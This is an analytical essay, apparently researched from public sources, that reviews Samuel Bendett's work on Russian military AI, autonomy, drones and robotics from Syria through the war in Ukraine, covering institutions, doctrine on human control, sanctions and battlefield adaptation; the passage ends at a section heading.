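# Samuel Bendett on Russian military AI, autonomy and drone warfare in Ukraine

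## Who Samuel Bendett is and how the analysis is made

Samuel Bendett is an analyst of Russian military technology who works mainly on drones, ground robots and artificial intelligence (AI). His main post is at CNA, where he is an adviser in the Russia Studies Program. CNA is a federally funded research centre that serves the US Department of the Navy (Bendett 2021, *Russian Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research, Development, Test & Evaluation (RDT&E)*). He is also an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, and a nonresident senior associate at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), according to Jacobsen's interview with him for International Policy Digest, *How Ukraine Became the World's Most Recorded War*. Before CNA he worked at the National Defense University on new technologies for government crisis response, and did research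 there for the Pentagon's policy and acquisition offices, according to CNAS's *Samuel Bendett* page. He has native fluency in Russian, according to CNA's *Samuel Bendett* page, which matters a good deal for this work.

Much of Bendett's audience is in the military or works closely with it. He is an honorary "mad scientist" with the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command and a subject-matter expert for a Defense Department information centre. He briefs officials, companies and academics, writes for defence outlets such as War on the Rocks and Defense One, and has discussed his research on the podcast of the Modern War Institute at West Point. General-interest newspapers and magazines also quote him, usually about a particular drone.

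### Who steers, and who chooses the target

An uncrewed system is a vehicle with no one aboard, piloted remotely by a person or by software. Uncrewed aircraft are called UAVs, or drones, and uncrewed ground vehicles are called UGVs; there are also uncrewed boats. An FPV ("first-person view") drone is a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers through its camera, usually into the target. A loitering munition circles over an area until the operator or the software finds a target, then dives on it. Electronic warfare uses radio signals to jam, deceive or locate an enemy's equipment, including the link between a drone and its pilot. A fibre-optic drone receives commands through a thin cable that it unspools in flight, so radio jamming cannot cut the link.

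Suppose a crew wants to destroy a supply truck parked behind a tree line. Under remote control, the pilot watches the video feed and steers the drone to the truck. If jamming cuts the link over the last few hundred metres, the drone probably misses. With terminal guidance, the pilot finds the truck and marks it as the target on the screen, and software steers the last stretch even if the link drops. A fully autonomous weapon would fly to the area, pick out the truck itself and attack it without anyone approving that target. A weapon has a "human in the loop" if a person must approve each strike. A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another by software, so a hundred drones flown by a hundred pilots are not a swarm.

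The Russian military uses the term "intellectualised warfare" for a future stage of war in which AI analyses the data and takes over more of the decisions. Two Russian organisations that come up repeatedly are the Ministry of Defence (MOD) and Rubicon (also spelled Rubikon), the centre for drone development, training and combat that the ministry founded in 2024.

All three attacks on the truck might look the same on video. This makes military AI harder to study from public sources and limits what Bendett can learn with his method.

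### From announcement to battlefield

The fullest account of the method is in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (Edmonds, Bendett et al., 2021), which eight CNA analysts wrote for the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). They spent a year on the subject and published more than twenty biweekly newsletters along the way. They collected Russian-language laws, official statements, manufacturers' product information, professional military journals and conference proceedings. The newsletters helped them map which ministries, companies and institutes worked together and identify where more research was needed. For the military chapters they relied mostly on Russian news reports. They warned that many of the people who speak and write about AI in these sources do not necessarily understand it. The team took advice from CNA's own AI specialists but did not offer the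 report as a technical review.

Russian sources are easier to collect than to interpret, because they often blur whether a weapon has been announced, tested, fielded with units or used in combat. In September 2022, an issue of CNA's newsletter *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2022) covered a light drone that the arms maker Almaz-Antey said it was completing. The company said the drone could fly a preloaded route without contact with its operator and that 90% of its components were Russian. CNA attributed each claim to the company and noted that it had not described the other 10%. On that evidence, the drone had only been announced. In another issue, CNA treated the drone maker Kronshtadt's talk of an all-domestic, sanctions-proof supply chain as a claim still to be tested. Later evidence supported that caution. By April 2026, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem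 for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) was citing Kronshtadt as a cautionary example of large promises about autonomy with little battlefield result.

Claims made at arms shows need the same care. At the Army 2024 exhibition outside Moscow, an MOD official told the state news agency TASS that every robotic system on display, "without any exception", had been tested in Ukraine (*Robots on display at Army 2024 arms show adapted to real warfare*, 2024). If that is true, all of those systems have moved from the first stage to the second. But the claim comes from one official at a sales event, and "tested" could mean a single outing.

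The last step is to compare the claims with what happens at the front. Seven months into the full-scale invasion, CNA (2022) published its analysts' reflections on the war. Russia had heavily emphasised AI before the war, yet their open-source collection had not identified any Russian military use of it in Ukraine. They cautioned that AI lacks the usual visual indicators. The finding shows what outsiders could see, but it is only weak evidence that Russia was not using AI there, because a new algorithm can't be recognised by its shape as a new tank can.

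Sometimes footage from the front does provide a usable check. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet-3, a Russian loitering munition with an automatic lock-on mode, locks onto an armoured vehicle and then veers off at the last moment into a pile of debris. One clip cannot establish how often this happened, but it shows that a feature can be in combat use and still work badly, which a list of fielded weapons would not show.

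Bendett had reached a similar position by May 2024. In CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* (2024), he wrote that the war had exposed a significant gap between what Russia says about its forces and what they can do, and that the same was likely true of AI. He could not say with confidence whether the MOD had used AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine. Some of the most important documents are also unavailable, including the MOD's classified 2014 programme for military robotics. Bendett had not seen the programme but wrote that it "no doubt" discusses autonomy and AI, which is a reasonable guess.

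### The case of the AI department

The MOD's AI department illustrates both the method and its weakness. In May 2021 Mikhail Osyko, a member of the government's Military-Industrial Commission, told a conference that the ministry would set up such a department, with its own budget, by 1 December that year, TASS reported. The deadline passed, and the announcement came on 17 August 2022, at that summer's arms show, according to *Russia military to develop weapons using artificial intelligence* (Buchaniec, 2022). Within days the department's chief, Vasily Yelistratov, said publicly that it was already using combat experience from Ukraine to make weapons "more efficient and smarter" (TASS, *Russia uses Ukraine combat experience to improve weapon systems*, 2022).

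CNA's analysts wrote that September that the department "may be central" to policy and that existing military AI projects would likely report to it. Eight months later, Bendett (2023) used firmer language in *Russian military debates AI development and use*, a paper for Ireland's Azure Forum. He compared the department to the Pentagon's JAIC and said its official role was to be the main AI node in the Russian military. He was still cautious about its practical powers, writing that this role "points to" authority over technologies and projects, which "may include" deciding what gets funded.

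In the interview with Jacobsen, Bendett said that in 2022 the MOD had announced a "Military AI Center", a clearinghouse for data and AI projects, and that "we've heard nothing more about it". The press list on CSIS's *Samuel Bendett* page dates the interview to 4 December 2025. This is consistent with the interview, in which Bendett refers to a Ukrainian figure from December 2024 as being from December of last year.

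The centre is almost certainly the same body as the department. The ministry, the year and the coordinating job all match, and CNA's review of 2022 mentions no second military body of this kind. English names for it also vary. TASS called it a department on 22 August 2022 and, three days later, a directorate in *Russian defense ministry introducing AI technologies in army* (2022). The word "center" may come from the National AI Center, a civilian body that the Russian government launched in September 2022. That would also explain why the Azure Forum paper dates the department's opening to September, when the ministry had announced it in August. This is a guess, but a mix-up of two similar names is likelier than a second military centre that left no other trace.

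If they are the same, "nothing more" is too strong. On 15 June 2023 the department held a meeting on standards and training with more than thirty defence companies, research organisations and military bodies, according to iis.ru (2023), a Russian website. Yelistratov returned to the arms show in August 2024, and the Russian Ministry of Defence's *ARMY 2024 Forum shows robotics adapted to real combat conditions* (2024) quoted him there under his title. That same week Defense News' *Russian defense plan kicks off separate AI development push* (2024) reported that the department was in place and that a dedicated AI budget line was coming, though officials would not say how much it would be.

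Bendett's remark can be read more generously. All these traces show that the department exists, holds meetings and has a chief who talks to reporters, but none shows it allocating money, setting requirements for a weapon or running the promised clearinghouse. In three years, little new public evidence had emerged on whether the MOD really coordinates its AI work through this office. The 2023 description of a "main node" rested on the office's official role, which is no stronger evidence than any other announcement.

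### What changed after February 2022

Bendett told Jacobsen that a significant amount of material on Russian AI and autonomy was public before the invasion, but that Russia now publishes far less, especially on the military side. Finding anything new can take a VPN or access to semi-restricted sources. He attributed the decline mainly to operational security, since neither army wants to show the other what it has. In the Azure Forum paper, he had already suspected that the more detailed arguments were continuing in classified settings.

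The Russian writing that does get published is often second-hand. By Bendett's account, a Russian article on military AI might spend three-quarters of its length summarising or translating Western sources on US and NATO programmes, and only a little at the end on Russia's own. Such an article is decent evidence of what Russian officers read and worry about but poor evidence of what Russian engineers are building, and a careless Western reader could mistake the Pentagon's plans for Moscow's. The problem predates the war. Edmonds and colleagues noticed in 2021 that Russian predictions of total autonomy drew partly on Russian interpretations of American intentions.

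Analysts also have other sources. After the invasion, much of the technical discussion moved to the messaging app Telegram, where, as CNA noted, Russian-language channels quickly became go-to sources on the war. Bondar's work for CSIS draws on more than 150 such channels, some of them closed or semi-closed groups of engineers and volunteers, and on interviews with Ukrainian military personnel. It also includes a count of 705 AI-related components identified in Russian uncrewed systems, physical evidence that is harder to exaggerate than a press release. These sources have their own biases, since volunteers have projects to promote and Ukrainian soldiers are a party to the war. A companion CSIS study, *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, still draws a good deal of information on standards and command software from the Russian journals.

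### Reading Russia through Ukraine

When Bendett lacks Russian evidence, he extrapolates from Ukraine. He told Jacobsen that analysts have to do this, and that whatever Ukraine is pursuing in military AI, Russia is "certainly doing so as well". The Ukrainian projects he had in mind were mostly about data. Ukraine had said that by December 2024 it had collected about two million hours of battlefield video, which can be used to train software to recognise targets.

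Several facts support this. Both armies fight in the same jammed airspace, both lose drone operators to enemy fire, and both would gain from aircraft that need less contact with a pilot. They also copy each other quickly. Russia fielded fibre-optic drones first, in 2024, and Ukraine followed. Russian officials also said repeatedly before 2022 that they wanted AI for data analysis, decision-making and uncrewed systems, and that aim has not changed since. Thirteen days after the interview's publication date, the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, told a year-end meeting that bringing AI into the military needed particular attention (TASS's *Introduction of AI technologies in military requires special attention*).

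Bendett's assumption about battlefield data was right. The best support for it doesn't depend on his inference: according to the companion CSIS study, the Russian military began a systematic effort in 2025 to collect drone video, operator telemetry and strike results, partly to train AI models.

The inference was right about the direction of Russian work, but it can't establish more than that. "Pursuing" can mean anything from a research contract to a weapon in daily use. An analyst who knows that Ukraine has a programme can't infer from that when Russia started its own, how much it spends or whether the result works. The evidence about Ukraine is also weak. In the same interview, Bendett described Ukraine's use of AI-enabled drones as limited, with operators worried that the software adapts poorly to even small changes on the battlefield. Inferring a Russian capability from a Ukrainian announcement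 therefore means assuming both that Ukraine is using what it announced and that Russia's equivalent is in use too.

The two armies also don't always develop in the same direction. In September 2022 CNA's analysts saw a sharp contrast between Ukraine, which was fielding many combat drones, and Russia, which was short of long-range ones and had no combat ground robots in the war. Bendett gave a reason the two might diverge again. He said Russia will keep using soldiers for its assaults as long as it has enough of them, and is more likely to shift to higher technology if the manpower runs out. That is hard to reconcile with "certainly". The pre-war statements are also a weak guide, since by his own account hardly anyone in 2021 was discussing the FPV drones that came to dominate the front.

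Another weakness is that the assumption is very hard to disprove. If Russian silence counts as secrecy, finding nothing can never count against it. The assumption can be tested with evidence that does not come through Russian officials, such as wreckage, intercepted signals or behaviour in flight. Such evidence revealed the V2U, a Russian drone that Moscow does not publicly acknowledge and that Bendett knows mainly from Ukrainian sources. The extent of its autonomy is still disputed.

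## Russia's military AI and robotics programme before and after the 2022 invasion

Until the mid-2010s, Russian companies designed military robots without a common policy on which ones the armed forces needed. The MOD tried to impose such a policy in 2014 with its classified programme, "Creation of Prospective Military Robotics through 2025". As Bendett wrote in *Red Robots Rising* (2017), the ministry also set up a robotics commission under the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and an annual conference to work out what the forces would need over the next 10 to 20 years. The government had founded the Advanced Research Foundation, its counterpart to the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, in 2012.

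### Syria as a testing ground

Russia's intervention in Syria in 2015 gave the Ministry of Defence (MOD) a much clearer idea of what it wanted. In a talk published in CNAS's *Transcript from Russian Advances in Military Automation and AI* (2020), Bendett said that industry had led most projects before Syria, but afterwards the MOD told industry what to build. The drone fleet grew from fewer than 200 in 2012–13 to more than 2,000 by 2020. In Syria, drones found targets, guided airstrikes and corrected artillery fire around the clock. Russian officers use the terms "reconnaissance-fire contour" and "reconnaissance-strike contour" for the chain that links the drone that sees a target to the gun or aircraft that hits it.

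Bendett told The Intercept (2019) that drone sorties rose from 400 a month at the start of the campaign to more than 1,000 by late 2017. He was relaying a claim by Russia's Ministry of Defence, but CNA's *Samuel Bendett* page omits that attribution from the same quotation. Edmonds and colleagues reported more than 23,000 flights by July 2018, or about 700 a month since the intervention began. The two figures are consistent, but neither confirms the other because both come from the ministry.

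These drones could find a target but not attack it. Russia had no true combat drone in Syria and left the strikes to artillery and piloted aircraft. Bendett said in 2019 that the campaign had made the Russian military want drones that could fly hundreds of kilometres and strike without risking a crew. Russia still had very few when it invaded Ukraine.

Ground robots did worse. The Uran-6, a mine-clearing machine, helped Russian sappers in recaptured areas, but the Uran-9, a combat robot, failed in Syria. It weighs about 10 tonnes and carries a cannon, a machine gun and anti-tank rockets, and in 2017 Russian and Western media had presented its prototype as a sign of things to come. In May 2019 Bendett said that the military was applying the lessons of that failure to its next ground vehicles. Two months later he said that the Syrian tests had led the MOD to work on a control system "capable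 of more independent action in combat", which suggests that remote control was at least part of the problem. The ministry still went ahead with the Uran-9, and Edmonds and colleagues reported in 2021 that it was entering service.

### The Okhotnik, swarms and the state

The most ambitious aircraft in the programme was the Okhotnik ("Hunter"), a 20-tonne stealth drone. The MOD announced that onboard AI would help it navigate and avoid air defences. In September 2019 it flew with the Su-57 fighter as a "loyal wingman", a drone that accompanies a piloted aircraft and takes orders from the pilot. The ministry later claimed that the pairing could replace whole squadrons of piloted aircraft, and in April 2021 an official said deliveries should begin in 2024. Bendett was cautious about the Okhotnik, which he described in 2019 as the heaviest and fastest drone Russia would have "if and when fielded".

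Russian announcements used the word "swarm" loosely. In the Kavkaz-2020 exercise, the military combined several types of reconnaissance drone into one group, which state media called a swarm. Edmonds and colleagues could not establish how many drones took part or whether software coordinated them. They had a similar doubt about a planned anti-submarine system, which a Russian newspaper had described as "several hunters" in a single network. Flock-93, a plan for a hundred drones to attack together, and Molniya, a jet-powered stealth drone from the manufacturer Kronshtadt, were still concepts. (The cheap Molniya drone that Russia later mass-produced for the war in Ukraine is a different aircraft, developed by volunteer engineers.) Bendett had judged in 2017 that Russia was behind the United States and China on swarms, and the 2021 evidence did not contradict him.

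In 2021 Edmonds and colleagues at CNA found that state-owned companies led Russian AI development and that federal money paid for a large part of it. They thought this would hurt Russia later, because developers had to work through a slow bureaucracy and the budget could not support every promising firm. They could not tell whether private companies were joining military projects. Five years later Bondar found that AI had worked best in firms that sell to both civilian and military customers, since these had more data and could test software in ordinary commercial use. That supports the earlier criticism. But Edmonds and colleagues did not foresee how much of the missing private initiative would come from volunteers and small workshops in response to the war. The state then paid to mass-produce their designs.

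### What officers want the machine to decide

Russian military writers separate "digitisation", the spread of information technology through the forces, from "intellectualisation", in which AI takes over creative tasks normally considered human. Neither word has an official definition. In the near term, software gathers data from drones, radars and satellites, compares the options and recommends one, and an officer decides. In the 2020 talk, Bendett described the aim as giving the human the best option so that he "can push the red button".

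In his 2023 paper for the Azure Forum, Bendett wrote that in the later stage people might mainly watch the battle, analyse decisions that robotic systems had made and monitor the attack commands. They would supervise strikes without necessarily approving each one, so there would no longer be a human in the loop. According to Defense One (2021), the CNA team reported that the MOD also expected AI eventually to let its command network find targets and assign missile strikes to them without human intervention. Russia's wartime practice has been more modest. According to CSIS, the military now applies AI selectively, where it helps in battle, rather than waiting for a complete system.

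Russia's leaders did not agree on how autonomous military AI should become. President Vladimir Putin said in 2020 that AI systems should remain "faithful assistants" under human control. A few weeks later Colonel-General Vladimir Zarudnitsky, head of a leading military academy, wrote that the move from human control to greater autonomy was inevitable and that Russia had to plan for it. Edmonds and colleagues found no Russian account of where human control would stop and independent action by machines would begin. In a compatible finding from outside CNA, the British think tank Chatham House (2021) concluded that Russian writers mostly discussed AI as a way to strengthen existing methods of war. The Russian military theorist Vasily Burenok, in an article reviewed by the NATO Defense College, complained that it had become fashionable to call almost any system with simple programmed commands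 "AI". Some of the Russian claims that analysts collect are therefore about ordinary automation.

In 2023 Bendett set out the argument of other Russian writers who doubt that a machine could ever replace a commander. They argue that a neural network learns from examples, which for military command come from expert knowledge, manuals and official documents, and that its solutions stay within that sample. A commander under pressure may try something risky and inventive that no manual recommends and the network would never have learned. Human judgement comes from a lifetime of experience, and this, the writers conclude, "does not fit into any computer program in principle".

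The argument is strongest against a network that imitates officers. A network can also learn by playing against itself in a simulation, in which case it is limited by the simulation's realism rather than by past human decisions. The argument also has little bearing on simpler tasks, such as recognising a tank, that do not require a lifetime of command experience. An army could therefore accept the whole argument and still let software choose targets.

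On 26 July 2022, five months into the invasion, the MOD adopted a "concept" for developing and using weapons with AI. Bendett wrote that it enshrines human control over "many aspects" of military AI, which leaves open whether humans control the rest. The text became public at the United Nations in March 2023. Russian diplomats had long stressed the human in the loop in UN debates on autonomous weapons, while Russian officials argued for as few restrictions on such weapons as possible. A public promise of human control supports both positions, so it should be read with caution.

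### AI in nuclear command

In his 2024 report for CNAS, Bendett judged that Russia was likely to apply AI to the command, management and use of its nuclear forces. Fox News presented this as a top Russian goal, but Bendett's comments to the broadcaster were milder. He said that officials repeatedly describe AI as a tool for analysis and decision-making, and he inferred from this that nuclear forces would be part of that larger effort, alongside human operators.

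Bendett's main example was Perimeter, a Soviet command system nicknamed the "Dead Hand" that analysts believe Russia still operates. The leadership switches it on in a crisis, and it can order retaliation if its sensors detect a nuclear attack and the leaders can no longer act. It probably does not do so alone, because a human crew is thought to check the sensor reports against the authority that the leaders delegated in advance. Leaders who trust the system have less reason to launch in a hurry on an uncertain warning. Edmonds and colleagues described Perimeter in 2021 in almost the same words that Bendett used in 2024, and both they and Bendett concluded that Russia prefers semi-automatic to fully automatic control. Perimeter shows that Moscow accepts automation in nuclear command, but it is not evidence of AI there.

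Russian planners fear that an American first strike with precision weapons could destroy so much of their nuclear arsenal that missile defences would stop the rest. They would have very little time to react, so they value the faster analysis AI could provide. In February 2021 Russian media reported that AI would help early-warning radars measure and assess incoming threats, but that no part of the system would "think" on its own. That year officers writing in the General Staff's journal wanted AI to analyse the military and political situation and leave the decision on nuclear use to people. The documented applications are more modest. Dmitry Stefanovich, writing for the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, described a proposed logistics system for mobile missile units and a neural network that estimates how much working life a missile's components have left.

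Most of this evidence is writing about AI. The European Leadership Network's literature survey, *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), based its sections on early warning and command mainly on Russian military journals, where officers argue about what should exist. Bendett's "likely" is reasonable for maintenance, logistics and warning, but the public evidence points against it for the decision to launch.

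### What the invasion tested

In the first two months of the invasion, Russia's drones performed poorly or did not appear at all. That June, Bendett (2022) asked in *To Robot or Not to Robot?* what he and other analysts had got wrong. He traced many of the losses to training. American forces practise against "red teams" whose job is to beat them. In the Russian exercises he had followed through the media, the drones always found the enemy, the enemy rarely took countermeasures and the drones' side always won. The reports usually called the opponents "saboteurs", which suggests a weaker force than a regular army. Russian commanders had also talked constantly about the lessons of Syria, and may have prepared their drone crews for air defences like those they had met there, which were much weaker than Ukraine's.

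Some pre-war expectations held. By the summer, Russian troops were using Orlan-10 drones to find targets for artillery, much as they had in Syria and in training, and small commercial quadcopters had spread to almost every kind of unit. Bendett concluded that Western analysts still had "a good grasp" of Russia's commitment to robotics and autonomy, and that future work should start from the war and treat pre-war analysis as background.

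This verdict is fair but rather generous, because Russia's commitment was the least doubtful part of the analysis and the easiest to learn from official statements. Russia's record of fielding what it announced, which was harder to judge, is mixed. In 2017 Bendett wrote that Moscow might field military robots faster than its Western counterparts, but he warned in the same essay that overlapping offices and tight budgets could hinder the programme. The warning proved more accurate than the suggestion about speed.

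Two months later, he was more critical of the MOD. In *The Ukraine war and its impact on Russian development of autonomous weapons*, Bendett (2022) pointed out that Russia had studied the 2020 war in Nagorno-Karabakh, where Azerbaijan's drones and loitering munitions devastated Armenian defences, and had still invaded with too few of either. Volunteers were filling the gap with Chinese-made DJI Mavic quadcopters. He thought the ministry needed to work out what its troops could use now rather than in an automated future. CNA added in its reflections that September that ground robots were clearing mines only sporadically, that no uncrewed vessels had appeared, and that a possible turn to Iran for drones exposed basic problems in Russian procurement. Bendett did not expect Russia to give up its larger plans. He said it would "shadowbox" the programmes of other major powers, whether the results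 came in five, ten or twenty years.

### Sanctions, specialists and foreign parts

Russia was short of AI specialists before the war, partly because many had left for better-paid jobs abroad. After February 2022 more IT workers emigrated, and sanctions cut Russia off from many of its usual suppliers of electronics. The government responded by pursuing "technological sovereignty", meaning less dependence on imports, and by funding domestic AI firms and training. Bondar reports that Russia wants 15,500 AI graduates a year by 2030, up from 3,048 in 2022, and about fourteen times its earlier computing capacity.

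Software has been the easier problem. Russian developers adapt large models that anyone can download, including Llama from the United States, Mistral from France, and Qwen and DeepSeek from China, so they do not have to train their own from scratch.

For hardware, Bendett expected Russia to rely on China, and he told Fox News that it could get around many sanctions through willing partners or through firms that did not know where their goods would end up. Bondar's count of 705 AI-related parts, drawn from a Ukrainian military intelligence database, seems at first to contradict him:

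| Component | Number identified | Share from US-based makers |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 465 | about 57% |
| Memory units | 122 | about 69% |
| Sensors | 118 | about 38% |

Chinese makers supplied less than 9% of the total. The parts include Nvidia's Jetson computers, found in a Shahed-136 attack drone and a V2U.

The two findings are compatible, because Bondar classified each part by where its maker is headquartered, not by who sold it to Russia. A chip from an American company can pass through a Chinese trader, and Bondar calls China the main channel for such parts. The KSE Institute (2026), a Ukrainian research centre, likewise found that China's share of Russia's imports of high-priority controlled goods rose from about 25–30% before the war to 75–85%. Indian firms have also shipped Russia servers containing $300 million worth of Nvidia chips and other advanced components.

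Bendett was right about the route, but the count also shows that Russia's access still depends heavily on American designs, which he had not stressed. This may be changing. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, said in May 2026 that Chinese parts were replacing Western ones in Shahed-type drones, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russian Shahed drones increasingly rely on Chinese parts* (2026). Vlasiuk took this as a sign that sanctions work. As a sanctions official he has an interest in that conclusion, but his claim can be checked against newer wreckage. The count covers parts from several years of war, so it may lag behind current production. It also cannot show how much autonomy the parts provided, since a processor that could run AI may have been doing something much simpler.

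### Does falling behind make Russia reckless?

Bendett's most important warning in the CNAS report was that the further Russia believes it has fallen behind the West in technology, the more vulnerable it may feel, and so the more risk it may accept in how it uses AI. Setbacks in Ukraine could therefore make Russian AI more dangerous even while they slow its development.

The V2U drone is the best evidence for this. Bondar considers it probably fully autonomous and writes that Russia has continued to use and refine it despite civilian casualties. If that is correct, Moscow has accepted a serious risk. But jamming explains the choice at least as well as a feeling of inferiority does, because a drone that needs no radio link is useful to any army whose links keep failing, whether it is ahead or behind.

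Russia's earlier behaviour doesn't fit the argument very well. In April 2019, when the Syrian campaign was going well for Moscow, Bendett said that the Russian military there was "taking risks they haven't taken before" with new weapons. When the war in Ukraine went badly in 2022, Russia mostly turned to Iranian drones, commercial quadcopters and more infantry, none of which required trusting AI. A country that falls behind also has less AI to misuse.

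Nuclear early warning would be a better test, because the pressure comes from fear of American technology rather than from jamming at the front. The Russian officers and experts who wrote about it openly feared American superiority but still wanted people to make the final decision. However, most of that writing predates the setbacks in Ukraine on which Bendett's argument depends.

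## How drones changed the fighting in Ukraine and what other armies can learn

Russia invaded Ukraine with about 2,000 drones. By 2024 each army was using more than a million a year, most of them cheap and easy to replace. At CSIS's public briefing *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* in May 2025, Bendett said that both sides now design, test and field new systems in weeks or months rather than years. In the Center for the National Interest's *The Drone War Over Ukraine (w/ Samuel Bendett)*, he estimated that a technical advantage lasts three weeks to three months before the other side copies or counters it.

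### Jamming, cables and relays

The Chinese Mavic quadcopters that soldiers first bought for reconnaissance cost about $2,000 each. Bondar, who spoke at the same briefing, said FPV drones cost between $200 and $1,000. These cheap drones could hit a single vehicle or trench, which helped Ukraine when it ran short of artillery shells. Bendett said both armies acknowledged that one drone crew could hold off an advancing platoon or even a company. But a typical FPV drone flew only 5 to 15 kilometres with a small charge, and its pilot lost control if the radio link failed.

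Jamming exploited that weakness. Russia's pre-war jammers were large systems mounted on vehicles, and their strong signals made them easy targets. Russian soldiers therefore began carrying small jammers in backpacks. These protect the soldiers nearby but reveal where they are, and some drones home in on the jamming signal. Bendett added that the jammers came from many factories and workshops, so their quality varied and they were hard to use together. Armies also have to combine jamming with detection, nets and shotguns. Units that don't tell each other where they are flying drones often bring down their own side's.

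Drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable cannot be jammed, and the cable carries a clearer picture than radio. Bondar presented the cable as Ukrainian developers' simple alternative to AI. Bendett said Russia was the first to use such drones at scale, in August 2024, against Ukrainian troops who had entered Russia's Kursk region. Both accounts can be right if Ukrainians were already working on the idea when Russia fielded it in large numbers. Bendett gave these drones much of the credit for driving the Ukrainians out of most of the region. That took until the following spring, so the advantage lasted longer than his three-month limit. Ukraine could copy the drones, but its own did not protect its supply trucks from Russian drones.

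A spool of fibre-optic cable is heavy, so the drone carries less explosive, and soldiers can still stop the drone with a net or a shotgun. In The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026), Rushton reported that the price of a 50-kilometre spool had risen from about $300 to $2,500, roughly seven times the price of a basic radio-controlled FPV drone. Both armies buy most of their cable from China, but Russia depends on it more. Even so, most Russian FPV drones still use radio. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026) describes a Russian force that in summer 2025 had 560 drones a day for attacking supply routes 5 to 10 kilometres behind the Ukrainian front. Only 111 of them used fibre-optic cable.

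Signal repeaters, often carried by other drones, gave radio-controlled drones more range by passing on the pilot's signal. Ukraine has developed a fixed-wing "mothership" that carries up to six FPV drones towards the enemy and relays their signals. But losing one repeater can cut off every drone that relies on it. Another Russian army in the same study listed repeaters and antennas among its priority targets. Russia has since adopted mesh networks, in which each drone can pass signals to the others, so the group depends less on any single relay. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) reported that Russia was using these networks to strike Kyiv with long-range drones that carry cameras.

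### Interceptors and ground robots

Ukraine developed interceptor drones to hunt the Russian reconnaissance aircraft watching the whole battlefield, and now also uses them to defend cities. A Ukrainian Sting interceptor costs about $2,300, while a Shahed-type attack drone costs at least $35,000, so the defender no longer has to spend more than the attacker. Russia launched 1,567 drones on 13 and 14 May 2026, and the Ukrainian Air Force said it shot down or suppressed 1,473 of them, which means 94 got through. An adviser to the defence minister credited interceptors with stopping about 30% of the drones attacking Ukraine. These are Ukraine's own figures.

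Intercepting drones requires fast aircraft and reliable communications, and Russia has responded to interceptors with jet-powered Shaheds. Kryzhanivska (2026) reported in *Ukraine Drone Brief* in November that new speed restrictions on Starshield, SpaceX's satellite service for governments, were hampering the crews who hunt these drones. After three days, every mission that used the service had reportedly failed.

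Drones made it deadly to drive or walk supplies to the front, so uncrewed ground vehicles took over part of that work and began bringing back the wounded. These vehicles cost more and take longer to develop than small aerial drones, and rough terrain limits where they can go. Bondar called shooting their least useful role, because a gun on a moving vehicle is hard to aim. Russia's ground vehicles are mostly radio-controlled, so they face the same jamming as aerial drones, and some are switching to cable. According to Bendett, Russian defence minister Belousov said that soldiers at the front had built the best ones he had seen.

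In December 2024, Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade sent FPV drones and ground robots armed with machine guns against Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, without any infantry. Bendett and David Kirichenko described it for the Modern War Institute as the first successful attack of its kind, using dozens of uncrewed systems. Soldiers were kept out of the line of fire but still made the decisions, and the operation needed a large number of people to control the machines remotely. The account comes from a sergeant in the brigade, which had an interest in presenting the attack as a success.

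Ukraine has since tried something similar across water. GEOpolitics' *Drones, Robots and the New Cost of War* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an uncrewed boat landed an armed ground robot on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit and withdrew. This account also comes from the brigade that carried out the operation. Neither case shows that robots can hold ground after attacking it.

### From volunteer workshops to a drone branch

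The volunteers and start-ups that began supplying the Russian army in 2022 form a network that Russians call the "People's VPK", after the Russian abbreviation for the military-industrial complex. Bendett described it as the nearest thing Russia has had to a private arms industry. Its members could buy commercial parts and change designs quickly, but quality varied, funding depended partly on donations, and good ideas often did not spread between units.

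Belousov founded Rubicon on 2 August 2024 to fix this. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026), its combat units get equipment directly from manufacturers and tell the manufacturers what needs changing. They usually attack Ukrainian drone crews and supply routes rather than infantry at the front, because troops who can't get food, ammunition or drones eventually have to leave their positions. They played a key part in retaking Kursk. CNN's Lister and Gak, in *Russia's drone revolution heaps pressure on Ukrainian defenses*, reported that Rubicon had turned a Ukrainian advantage into a vulnerability.

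Rubicon grew from about 1,450 people in March 2025 to about 5,000 a year later, and lowered its entry standards to do so. It also took drone crews from regular units. Ukraine had a similar problem when its elite drone units took many of the best pilots from ordinary brigades. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Efforts to Centralize Drone Units May Degrade Russian Drone Operations* warned in late 2024 that centralisation might slow Russian innovation. For most of 2025 that looked wrong, since Rubicon adapted faster than the rest of the army. The warning looks more plausible now that Rubicon has expanded so quickly.

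Russia then created a separate branch of its armed forces for drones. The MOD announced the plan in December 2024, several months after Ukraine created its own Unmanned Systems Forces, and set up a headquarters in March 2025. Bendett expected the branch to be ready that September or October, which was about right. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare* dates Putin's order creating it to autumn 2025.

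The new branch had about 87,000 people at the end of 2025 and aimed for 165,000 a year later. Parfonov (2026), in *Russia’s Unmanned Systems Forces Become Wildcard in Moscow’s Military Modernization*, described a longer-term plan for nearly 210,000 people and a funding gap of about $900 million. Recruitment may be a bigger obstacle. Dmytro Putiata, a Ukrainian drone operator who studies the Russian forces, told The Kyiv Independent that a drive to recruit students had reached only 16% of its target in four months. Many educated young Russians fear that the army will send them into infantry assaults whatever their contract says.

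Rubicon may not remain at the centre of this system. Its former commander now leads the 50th "Varyag" Unmanned Systems Brigade and took about 600 of Rubicon's people with him. The brigade plans to grow from 1,300 people to 7,000, so it is competing with Rubicon for scarce pilots.

### Production and the balance in 2026

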